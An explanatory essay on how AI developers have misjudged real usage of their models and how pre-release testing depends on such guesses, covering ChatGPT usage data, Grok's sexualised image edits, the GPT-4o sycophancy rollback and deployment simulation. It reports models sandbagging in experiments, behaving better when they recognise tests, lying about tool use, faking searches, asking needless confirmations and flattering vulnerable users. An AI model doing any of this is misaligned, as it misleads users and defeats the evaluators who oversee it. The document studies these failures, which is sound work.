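Early users differ from later ones more for some releases than for others. When a developer updates a popular chatbot, the new model goes to people who already use the product, so the first week's users may be much like the following month's. A new affordance (something a product newly lets users do, such as having a model operate a computer for them) is more likely to attract programmers and enthusiasts first. Usage data from the first months may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone else will do with it.

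Unlike the telephone, most AI products don't need other users to be useful. A one-to-one chatbot can help its first user draft a letter as well as it can help its millionth, so early figures don't understate that use in the way early telephone figures understated social calls. Products that connect people or models to each other are exceptions. An AI agent that arranges meetings with other people's agents would have few to deal with at 5% adoption, and its developer could easily conclude that nobody wanted to use it for arranging meetings.

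## Have AI developers been surprised by how their models are used?

OpenAI has left the fullest record of what an AI developer expected. It published its fears about two early language models, and since 2025 it has published figures on what people do with ChatGPT. But it didn't quantify its expectations, so readers have to infer how it ranked the uses from what it stressed and what it built defences against.

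### Fake news and medical spam

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text convincingly for several paragraphs, and held back the full version because it feared misuse. It warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). It also said there could be other harms it couldn't yet anticipate. The announcement listed useful applications too, starting with writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents".

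OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over the next nine months. When it published the full model that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" (quoted in Sophos, 2019), though it added that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The model was probably good enough to fool people. In a Cornell University study described by MIT Technology Review, readers took its articles for genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles. OpenAI had judged GPT-2's abilities correctly but, at least for the time being, had been wrong to expect people to misuse them.

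Whether OpenAI had been too cautious is still in dispute. Fortune (2025) reports that the company came to see its worries about GPT-2 as overblown, and that Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. Brundage thought the caution had been reasonable given what anyone knew in 2019. The lack of misuse doesn't settle the matter. Few people may have wanted to automate propaganda, GPT-2 may have been too erratic to be useful for it, or the staged release may have given others time to prepare. OpenAI's list also had no dates. The forecast looks more premature than wrong, since criminals and propagandists did take up language models some years later, when better ones existed.

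The result was clearer with GPT-3. OpenAI began letting outside developers build on it in June 2020, and described what it learned in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading content under false identities. Its usage rules and detection systems reflected that worry. It also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because people running earlier campaigns had written long articles by hand.

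OpenAI then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies. The cap on length made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI began to suspect that short posts boosting a misleading story were the greater danger.

OpenAI says it either hadn't anticipated these uses (omission) or had anticipated them but "didn't expect [them] to be so prevalent" (misranking). It doesn't say which example belongs to which category. The medical spam looks like misranking, since spam was on the 2019 list and anyone could have designed a test for it. The racist role play is closer to an omission, because the nearest item on the list is abusive content for social media, which people write to hurt somebody else, whereas a private fantasy has no audience.

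These counts include only the misuse that OpenAI noticed. Influence operations may have been more common than they appeared, because propagandists try to look like ordinary customers, while people acting out fantasies have less reason to.

OpenAI also misjudged GPT-3, which it at first regarded as an internal research artifact. It therefore filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. As research on long-term safety, it later trained a version called InstructGPT to follow users' intentions, and found that developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original.

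### A launch that nobody expected much from

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", meant to collect feedback. According to The Atlantic, employees had placed bets on how many people would be using it after a week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week.

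This is good evidence that OpenAI misjudged how many people would use ChatGPT, though people often cite it as proof that the company didn't know what it had made. It is weak evidence that OpenAI misjudged what they would use it for. The sample conversations on the launch page included help with a bug in a program, a theorem in number theory and a note to new neighbours, and people still use ChatGPT for all of these.

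Misjudging the number of users can still spoil a test plan, because it changes how much a rare use matters. ChatGPT's 700 million users send 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. A use that makes up 0.4% of those messages comes to 72 million messages a week. If ChatGPT had only 100,000 users sending messages at the same rate, that use would come to about 10,000.

### From drafting to advice

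Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, used a language model to categorize a sample of messages that adults sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by deeplearning.ai, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. The small categories attracted as much attention as the large ones. Programming made up 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025).

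The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages a little more than tripled over that year, while non-work messages grew about eightfold.

A shift like this can come from new users with different interests or from existing users who change their habits. Chatterji and colleagues attribute it mainly to changing habits. The economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) adds that people who joined later sent somewhat more non-work messages, but the differences were small, and most messages were unrelated to work regardless of when people joined. Early users' initial habits can therefore be a poor guide to their later ones, so a developer who had carefully studied the first enthusiasts would have needed to study them again a year later.

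OpenAI now publishes newer figures, through September 2026, in a monthly series called Signals, which is based on a million consumer messages a month. Rijo (2026) examined the series' files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
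| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything unrelated to work | 48.4% | 67.8% |

Chatterji and colleagues found a non-work majority in June 2024, but the revised series shows a narrow majority for work a month later. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that OpenAI enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months. In the revised series, work's share falls over the whole period, although comparing the original non-work figure of 73% for June 2025 with the revised 67.8% for September 2026 would suggest that it rose. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that looking things up now accounts for about as many messages as writing, but that its rise is smaller than in the earlier data.

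The steep fall in programming should be interpreted even more cautiously. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Many of the programmers who dropped out of the data have presumably moved to tools it doesn't cover.

OpenAI at most misranked the uses of ChatGPT when it failed to foresee that advice would lead, and the case for even that is weak. In 2019 the company expected writing assistants, and writing was the largest use of ChatGPT in mid-2024. It also expected "dialogue agents", a prediction so vague that nearly anything a person types into ChatGPT would confirm it. Nobody could have used it to design a test of advice about knee pain. People outside the company were more clearly surprised. Economists had studied chatbots mostly for their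 effect on paid work, and Rijo notes that for most of ChatGPT's commercial life people described it as an office tool.

Developers can more easily predict uses that they create themselves. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image tool that April. OpenAI must have expected more images, but it is less likely to have expected that media would make up more than one message in ten in Brazil and Colombia.

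### The product matters as much as the model

People use other products quite differently from ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began sorting conversations into work, coursework and personal use in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). In a later 2026 edition, it found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Weekend conversations were less often about business letters and slide decks and more often about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked at about five in the morning. A developer that sampled conversations only during office hours would underestimate how often tired or unhappy people use its model.

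Programming also makes up a far larger share of use at Anthropic. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude's use, while programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT's. The two firms count differently, since Anthropic's figure covers a whole group of occupations. They also attract different customers, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has been one of its main attractions.

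Claude Code is also the best recent example of a developer admitting to a surprise. When Anthropic introduced Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026, it said that it had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that they had, but that they soon began using it for almost everything else. Anthropic had correctly forecast the dominant use, and the other work was an emergent use. Anthropic responded by building a better version for everyone, much as the operators of Gretel had when a user broke into their help channel.

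Only a year earlier, most use of Claude was conversation, but much of it now consists of long tasks that the model carries out with little help. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude. Someone writing a blog post typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat product, but sends just one message in Claude Code.

Products can also narrow what people use AI for. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that only a little over 2% of messages in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that firms give to their employees, were for informal chat or entertainment. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classed 16.7% of the Australian conversations in WildChat as self-expression. WildChat is a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Differences between Australians and office workers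 elsewhere probably don't explain a gap this large. Employees have good reason not to write about a divorce on an account that belongs to their firm, and the people who try out a free research chatbot are an unusual group.

The contrast is largest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Role play made up about half of the text that open-weight models processed through the service, while programming had become the largest use across all models.

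That half can't be compared directly with the 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, because OpenRouter counts text rather than messages, and a role-playing app usually sends the whole story so far with each new line. If a story has reached 10,000 words, adding one sentence sends as much text as a hundred requests of 100 words each. People who want sexual or violent stories also have a reason to avoid ChatGPT, which refuses many of them. Still, the counting is unlikely to explain all of the gap, and role play may well be the dominant use of some open-weight models by time as well as by text. Their makers could easily miss this, because they get no record of what people do with a model on a home computer.

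### Do people use chatbots for companionship?

In April 2025 the Harvard Business Review published Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking of how people were using generative AI, with therapy and companionship in first place. A few months later, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed American teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Chatterji and colleagues then reported that relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic had found in June 2025 that companionship and role play combined made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. Some commentators thought the low figures refuted the high ones.

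Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different people. The ChatGPT figures exclude anyone under 18, while Common Sense Media surveyed only people under 18, many of whom had in mind apps built for companionship. Companionship is the intended use of those apps, so it is not a surprise there. Zao-Sanders worked from posts in online forums, and people are much more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a bereavement than about one that shortened an email. Popular histories overrepresent surprising inventions through the same kind of selection. His ranking is therefore weak evidence of how common each use is, though it may be better evidence of which uses people care about.

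The share of users who discuss a topic can also be much larger than the topic's share of messages. On average, ChatGPT users sent about 110 messages a month in mid-2025, and about two of those (1.9%) were about relationships and personal reflection. If 30% of users sent all of these messages, they would have averaged about seven a month each. A survey asking whether people ever talk to ChatGPT about their personal lives would then find that 30% do, and the 1.9% figure would be just as accurate.

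The same 1.9% of messages, about 340 million a week, could also come from a very different pattern of use. If 1% of users sent half of them, those seven million people would each send about 24 a week. Actual use may be closer to this pattern, because a study by OpenAI and MIT found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users. A developer can't tell from the share of messages whether many people occasionally confide in its product or a few depend on it.

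Conversations can also be hard to classify by topic. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its title with a separate study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations that a classifier had marked as mainly expressive. Very few only expressed emotion. People described a long-distance relationship and asked whether the age gap was acceptable, or listed their symptoms before asking what a new medicine did. A system that gives each message a single topic, such as relationships or health advice, misses part of what these messages contain. Because only one person read the conversations, the reading shows what they look like but not how common each kind is.

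Their data also suggest that this use is growing. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth in all four countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also compared the first and last three active months of 449 people with long histories. The expressive share was 13.7 percentage points higher in the later months, and it rose for 81% of these people. A fifth is too high as an estimate of companionship, because their definition includes statements and reflections as well as feelings, and their participants do paid online tasks and are mostly young men. But these limitations don't easily explain the rise within the same people.

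OpenAI probably ranked personal advice too low among the uses it expected for ChatGPT. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, it named emotional reliance as something to study. After it withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made the model flatter users, it wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of a year earlier. Rejection doesn't explain this misjudgment, because OpenAI was not trying to stop such conversations.

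Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also suggest how a developer could miss an omission. Categories written in advance tend to pick up the uses the developer already had in mind. When the researchers let a program group the conversations without fixed categories, it found clusters, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, that OpenAI's scheme spreads across general headings. Another cluster, schemes for earning money online, made up nearly 6% of conversations in both India and Pakistan. A developer could publish a monthly report with seven topics for years without either use showing up in it.

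### Undressing people with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and people can use it inside the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok. Within days, users were replying to photographs of women, and in some cases children, with instructions to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok was posting the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

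Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. In January xAI limited the image tools on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

xAI could hardly have overlooked this use. Its own rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and apps that undress people in photographs had existed since at least 2019. In the summer of 2025, xAI had released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, which catered to closely related tastes. Consumer and child-safety groups wrote to warn that a flood of non-consensual sexual images was likely to follow.

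The volume may still have surprised xAI, because making such an image used to require finding a special app and now took one sentence under someone's photo. If so, the error was a misranking. It could also be the forecasting error that sometimes comes with rejection, if xAI planned as though people would obey the rule. But xAI may have misjudged nothing, and may have expected the abuse and released the feature anyway. No public document shows what its staff predicted, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

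Neglect seems the fairest description on the evidence so far, because it applies whether or not xAI foresaw the problem. A tester could have found it in minutes by uploading a photograph of a clothed adult and making the obvious request. Either xAI ran that test and released the feature despite the result, or it skipped a check that the August letter had practically described.

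## What do tests before release assume about use?

Before anyone could test Grok for this problem, someone had to guess that users might ask for such pictures. Every pre-deployment evaluation relies on a similar guess about use, but where the guess comes in depends on the kind of test.

### The guess in each kind of test

| Kind of test | What testers do | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark suite | Score the model on fixed sets of tasks | Which tasks people will bring, and in what proportions |
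| Capability evaluation | Push the model to do its best at something difficult or dangerous | Which abilities matter, and what tools and skills users will have |
| Red-teaming | Play an attacker and try to make the model misbehave | Who will attack, what they want and how hard they will try |
| Behaviour evaluation | Put the model in chosen situations and record what it tends to do | Which situations will arise, and who will be in them |
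| Small live trial | Give the model to a few real users and track their reactions | Whether later users will resemble these, and whether harm would show in their reactions |

Bengio and colleagues define a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks designed to represent real-world usage. The proportions matter as much as the tasks. If a benchmark contains 900 arithmetic problems and 100 requests for letters, its average score gives arithmetic nine times the weight of letters, even if whoever assembled it took the questions that were easiest to find. Edison's newspaper test covered only dictation, so it gave music no weight.

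Red teams depend less on a fixed list, because they can adapt to the system and follow up on anything that looks odd. But Bengio and colleagues report that the results vary with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and whether the model has tools. A team told to look for bomb recipes probably won't test how the model responds to someone asking whether to leave their husband.

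Behaviour evaluations, like capability evaluations, usually leave out who the user is and what they intend, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025). Advice on eating less may be fine for most people who ask for it but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The person at risk may also not be a user. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that AI often harms children through material about them that other people make or share. A test that covers only how a chatbot talks to children would miss this harm.

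Most published safety tests cover harms that somebody had already thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for predefined risks, 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, and only 2 look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. Developers' private tests may be broader.

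Small live trials avoid much of the guessing, because real users bring their own requests. Developers usually run them as A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. But *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that users may change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. A short trial can't show that. The developer also has to choose which reactions to count.

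### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, whose main model was GPT-4o. OpenAI revised the model's personality and helpfulness every few months. One of these revisions went wrong, and OpenAI published the fullest account of it, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write replies, rating them with several reward signals, and making highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

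The new version then went through OpenAI's usual review:

- Offline tests, which use prepared questions to check maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do, though they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
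- Some of the experts who chatted with the model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't told them to look for.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. When its metrics conflicted with its testers' doubts, the company relied on the metrics.

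The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they had seen that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT told them it was proud of them. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

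The live trial had a weakness that more users wouldn't have fixed. In its A/B tests, OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other reactions, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so the trial partly tested whether the training had worked. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

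Averages can also hide harm in an uncommon use. Suppose a trial collects 100,000 ratings, of which 2,000 are for personal advice. The update makes 1,000 of those replies harmful, and all 1,000 users switch from thumbs up to thumbs down. But 5,000 people with other requests switch from thumbs down to thumbs up because the model has become friendlier. The new version therefore gets 4,000 more thumbs up than the old one. The real result was probably even more misleading, because many people who receive a flattering but harmful reply will give it a thumbs up.

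### Would a better usage forecast have helped?

OpenAI later wrote that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus" at the time. If it had expected more of this use, it would have had good reason to test long personal conversations separately and to examine ratings from the people having them apart from other users' ratings. It might also have made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process sooner.

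But OpenAI didn't need a usage forecast to know that it should test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, and cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored well-written flattery above accurate corrections. Sycophancy also does harm in ordinary work, because someone who asks for criticism of a business plan needs an honest answer as much as someone who asks about a marriage.

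A forecast of use also would not have changed what a thumbs up measures, or settled whether to trust the testers or the A/B test. Those two problems were errors of measurement and judgement. Underestimating how much people would use the model for personal advice may explain why nobody treated the missing test as urgent, but it was probably not the main cause of the failure.

More benchmarks of the usual kind might not have helped either. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a tester has to look for these errors directly to catch them.

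Most of the remedies OpenAI promised addressed measurement and judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to make personal advice a more meaningful part of its safety work, which corrects its forecast of how people would use the model.

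### What release tests cover in 2026

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much release testing now covers personal conversations. OpenAI tests how the model treats users under 18 in six categories, including emotional reliance. It also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Other tests cover attempts to bypass the model's safety training, instructions hidden in web pages and documents, and harmful actions by a model that operates other software.

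OpenAI draws many of these tests from real conversations, choosing difficult ones that its existing models handled badly. This makes the topics and wording more realistic than if employees had invented them, but it limits the tests to uses that people have already found. Because the cases are chosen for difficulty, OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A developer can use such a test to learn whether a new model handles hard cases better than the old one, but not to predict how many people will get a bad answer after release.

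For coding, OpenAI came closer to sampling ordinary work. It ran Astra in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a method related to deployment simulation (replaying past conversations with an unreleased model). Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. These tasks are a good sample of how OpenAI's staff use a coding agent, but they may poorly represent how a small shop would use one to build a website.

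Anthropic's standard tests cover similar ground. For Claude Opus 5, they included Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. Such tests do catch problems. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, while it worked on training for future models. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Such a fix assumes that people use the model through claude.ai. Someone who uses it through another company's app gets that company's system prompt instead.

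Developers publish less about effects on society at large. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. Developers reported little on matters such as bias and privacy, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. In interviews, developers said they gave these disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell the product or comply with a rule. Developers may also run tests that they don't report.

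### Do capability evaluations need a forecast?

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that the most important tests, capability evaluations, don't depend on a usage forecast. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how many people ask it to, and if it can, even one user among 700 million who asks is too many.

This is a good argument for the most severe harms, but testers still have to predict how people will use a model when they choose which dangers to test for. They look for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks because they can imagine who would want that help and why. They are unlikely to test an ability that nobody has connected with a harmful use.

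Testers also measure only what they managed to get the model to do with the tools they gave it and the time they had, which is narrower than what is possible. Bengio and colleagues note that some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

New tools can extend what a model does after it has been tested. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI added these agents itself and could update its own card, but often another firm builds the model into a new product. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the example of a general-purpose model that passes standard red-team benchmarks and is then used in a companion app. Wang, Selbst and colleagues add that further training and different prompts can make the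 same model behave quite differently on what seems to be the same task.

The GPT-4o update points to another limit of the argument from capability. Any chatbot can flatter people, so a test of whether a model can do it would give the same result for all of them. It mattered how often GPT-4o flattered people and whom it flattered, which depends on both its behaviour and its users. The argument therefore works only for a short list of catastrophic harms that testers can name, and even then only for the tools and methods they tried. It doesn't cover harms that arise from ordinary abilities and accumulate over millions of conversations.

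Testing can still be useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues against critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and suggests asking which claims a particular test can support. For example, if a model correctly refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, the model would fail about once every three days if people made 100 such requests a day, but about 3,000 times a day if they made a million. The 0.3% limit holds only if the 1,000 requests were a random sample of the harmful requests people really make, so it still depends on a guess about use.

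### How well do benchmarks match use?

Several recent studies have compared what benchmarks cover with how people use models. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) compared the benchmarks that seven AI companies cited for their models with a dataset of more than four million Claude prompts. They sorted the 100 most common work tasks, which made up just over half of all use, into six overlapping kinds of help. Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of this use and reviewing someone's work to 58.9%.

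The companies' benchmarks covered technical assistance, finding information and summarising. A broader search found two benchmarks for writing but no widely adopted one for reviewing work. Miller and Tang assigned the tasks to categories by hand. The dataset describes each prompt as a task from some occupation, so their study is a poor guide to personal use.

Tests of AI agents lean heavily towards programming. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto the American labour market. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. The researchers suspect that programming is favoured because it is convenient to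 test. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while a manager's decision may take a year to judge.

However, employment is a questionable standard, since people don't use AI in proportion to how many work in each job. Programming also makes up a far larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's, so the same benchmarks can suit one product much better than another.

A benchmark doesn't need to be large to cover many kinds of work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that GDPval, with 220 tasks, touched 47.8% of the fields of work they distinguished, while SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems, touched 13%.

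Counting the benchmarks for an activity can overstate how well they test it, though. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to 24 of 41 standard work activities, leaving 17 physical and managerial ones with none. Of the 21 benchmarks assigned to "Assisting and caring for others", nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and another tests knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

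A benchmark can also cover the right subject with questions unlike those users ask. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 questions that people had asked chatbots about climate change with about 3,000 from a benchmark. About 60% of the benchmark questions asked for a fact, a share roughly 40 percentage points higher than among the users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. They also asked about climate policy and the shift to cleaner energy, which were almost absent from the benchmark because it focused on atmospheric science. Even on atmospheric science, users' questions called for different kinds of answer from the benchmark's.

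This comparison is a little unfair because the benchmark was meant to test graduate-level science, with questions that language models generated from textbooks. But it would be a problem if a developer used a high score to claim that its chatbot is good at answering the public's questions about climate change.

People also work with a model in ways that a single question doesn't capture. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) used the WildChat collection to study how people write stories with a chatbot. People often revised an earlier prompt and tried again, whereas story benchmarks mostly use short, artificial prompts. When the researchers could trace a prompt to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. A tester who replayed single conversations would therefore miss most of the revising.

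A mismatch between tests and use matters less if models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues grant that programming skill could speed up many other kinds of work. But Wang, Selbst and colleagues call the link between general capabilities and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous", and the experiment with warm-sounding models supports their view.

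Developers could correct some of the mismatch without writing new tests. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how common that kind is in real use. This is the same calculation as for the question app, and it also works for harmless uses if the developer keeps a separate score for each use instead of a single average. But it doesn't work for uses that haven't been tested, such as the app's contracts. Miller and Tang, for example, could estimate how much people used Claude to review their work but had no failure rate to multiply that by.

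## Can past conversations predict how the next model will behave?

A developer can take conversations that people have had with the current model and have the next model answer them. Before release, the developer can then measure how common each use is from recent traffic, instead of guessing, and how often the next model fails at it. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on successive models in the GPT-5 series. They were judging their own employer's method, but they report its failures in some detail.

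### One reply at a time

The simulation has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add anything important to the list, fix the instructions for the graders (language models that label each reply), and count how often each fault occurs. These rates are the forecast.
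5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for a train time and then for help telling their sister they won't be at her wedding. If the researchers sample the second message, the new model receives the question about the train, the old model's answer and the message about the wedding, and writes its own reply. The simulation stops there, so it can't show how the person would have reacted. Williams and colleagues tried continuing for several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates didn't improve much.

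The fifth step is unusual because a forecast, such as 25 hateful replies per 100,000, can turn out to be wrong after release, whereas a benchmark score doesn't predict anything in particular.

Real conversations also help because models can often recognise invented tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" seem to have made many of the conventional tests recognisable.

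### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of fault using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven categories covered content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, and nine covered signs of misalignment, such as inventing the results of a web search.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the work, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times the median. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show the range:

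| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, since the rate had tripled and nobody could have guessed that from the previous model's figures. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can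 rely on the method in its current form.

The error in forecasting emotional reliance matters more for studying how use changes, because OpenAI had already underestimated personal conversations once. The forecast was for a slight decrease, but the rate went up two and a half times. The same thing happened with replies that reinforce delusions, though the numbers were much smaller.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the difficult prompts in OpenAI's system cards. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

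Part of this gap comes from extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures in any of the models. They therefore predicted no change three times, and each counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. It is fair to count the ties, since a test that every model passes provides no warning. But the simulation's successes on extremism were fragile, because its forecast of 1.3 cases per 100,000 for each model amounts to only two or three replies in a sample of about 200,000 conversations.

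### Against a forecast of no change

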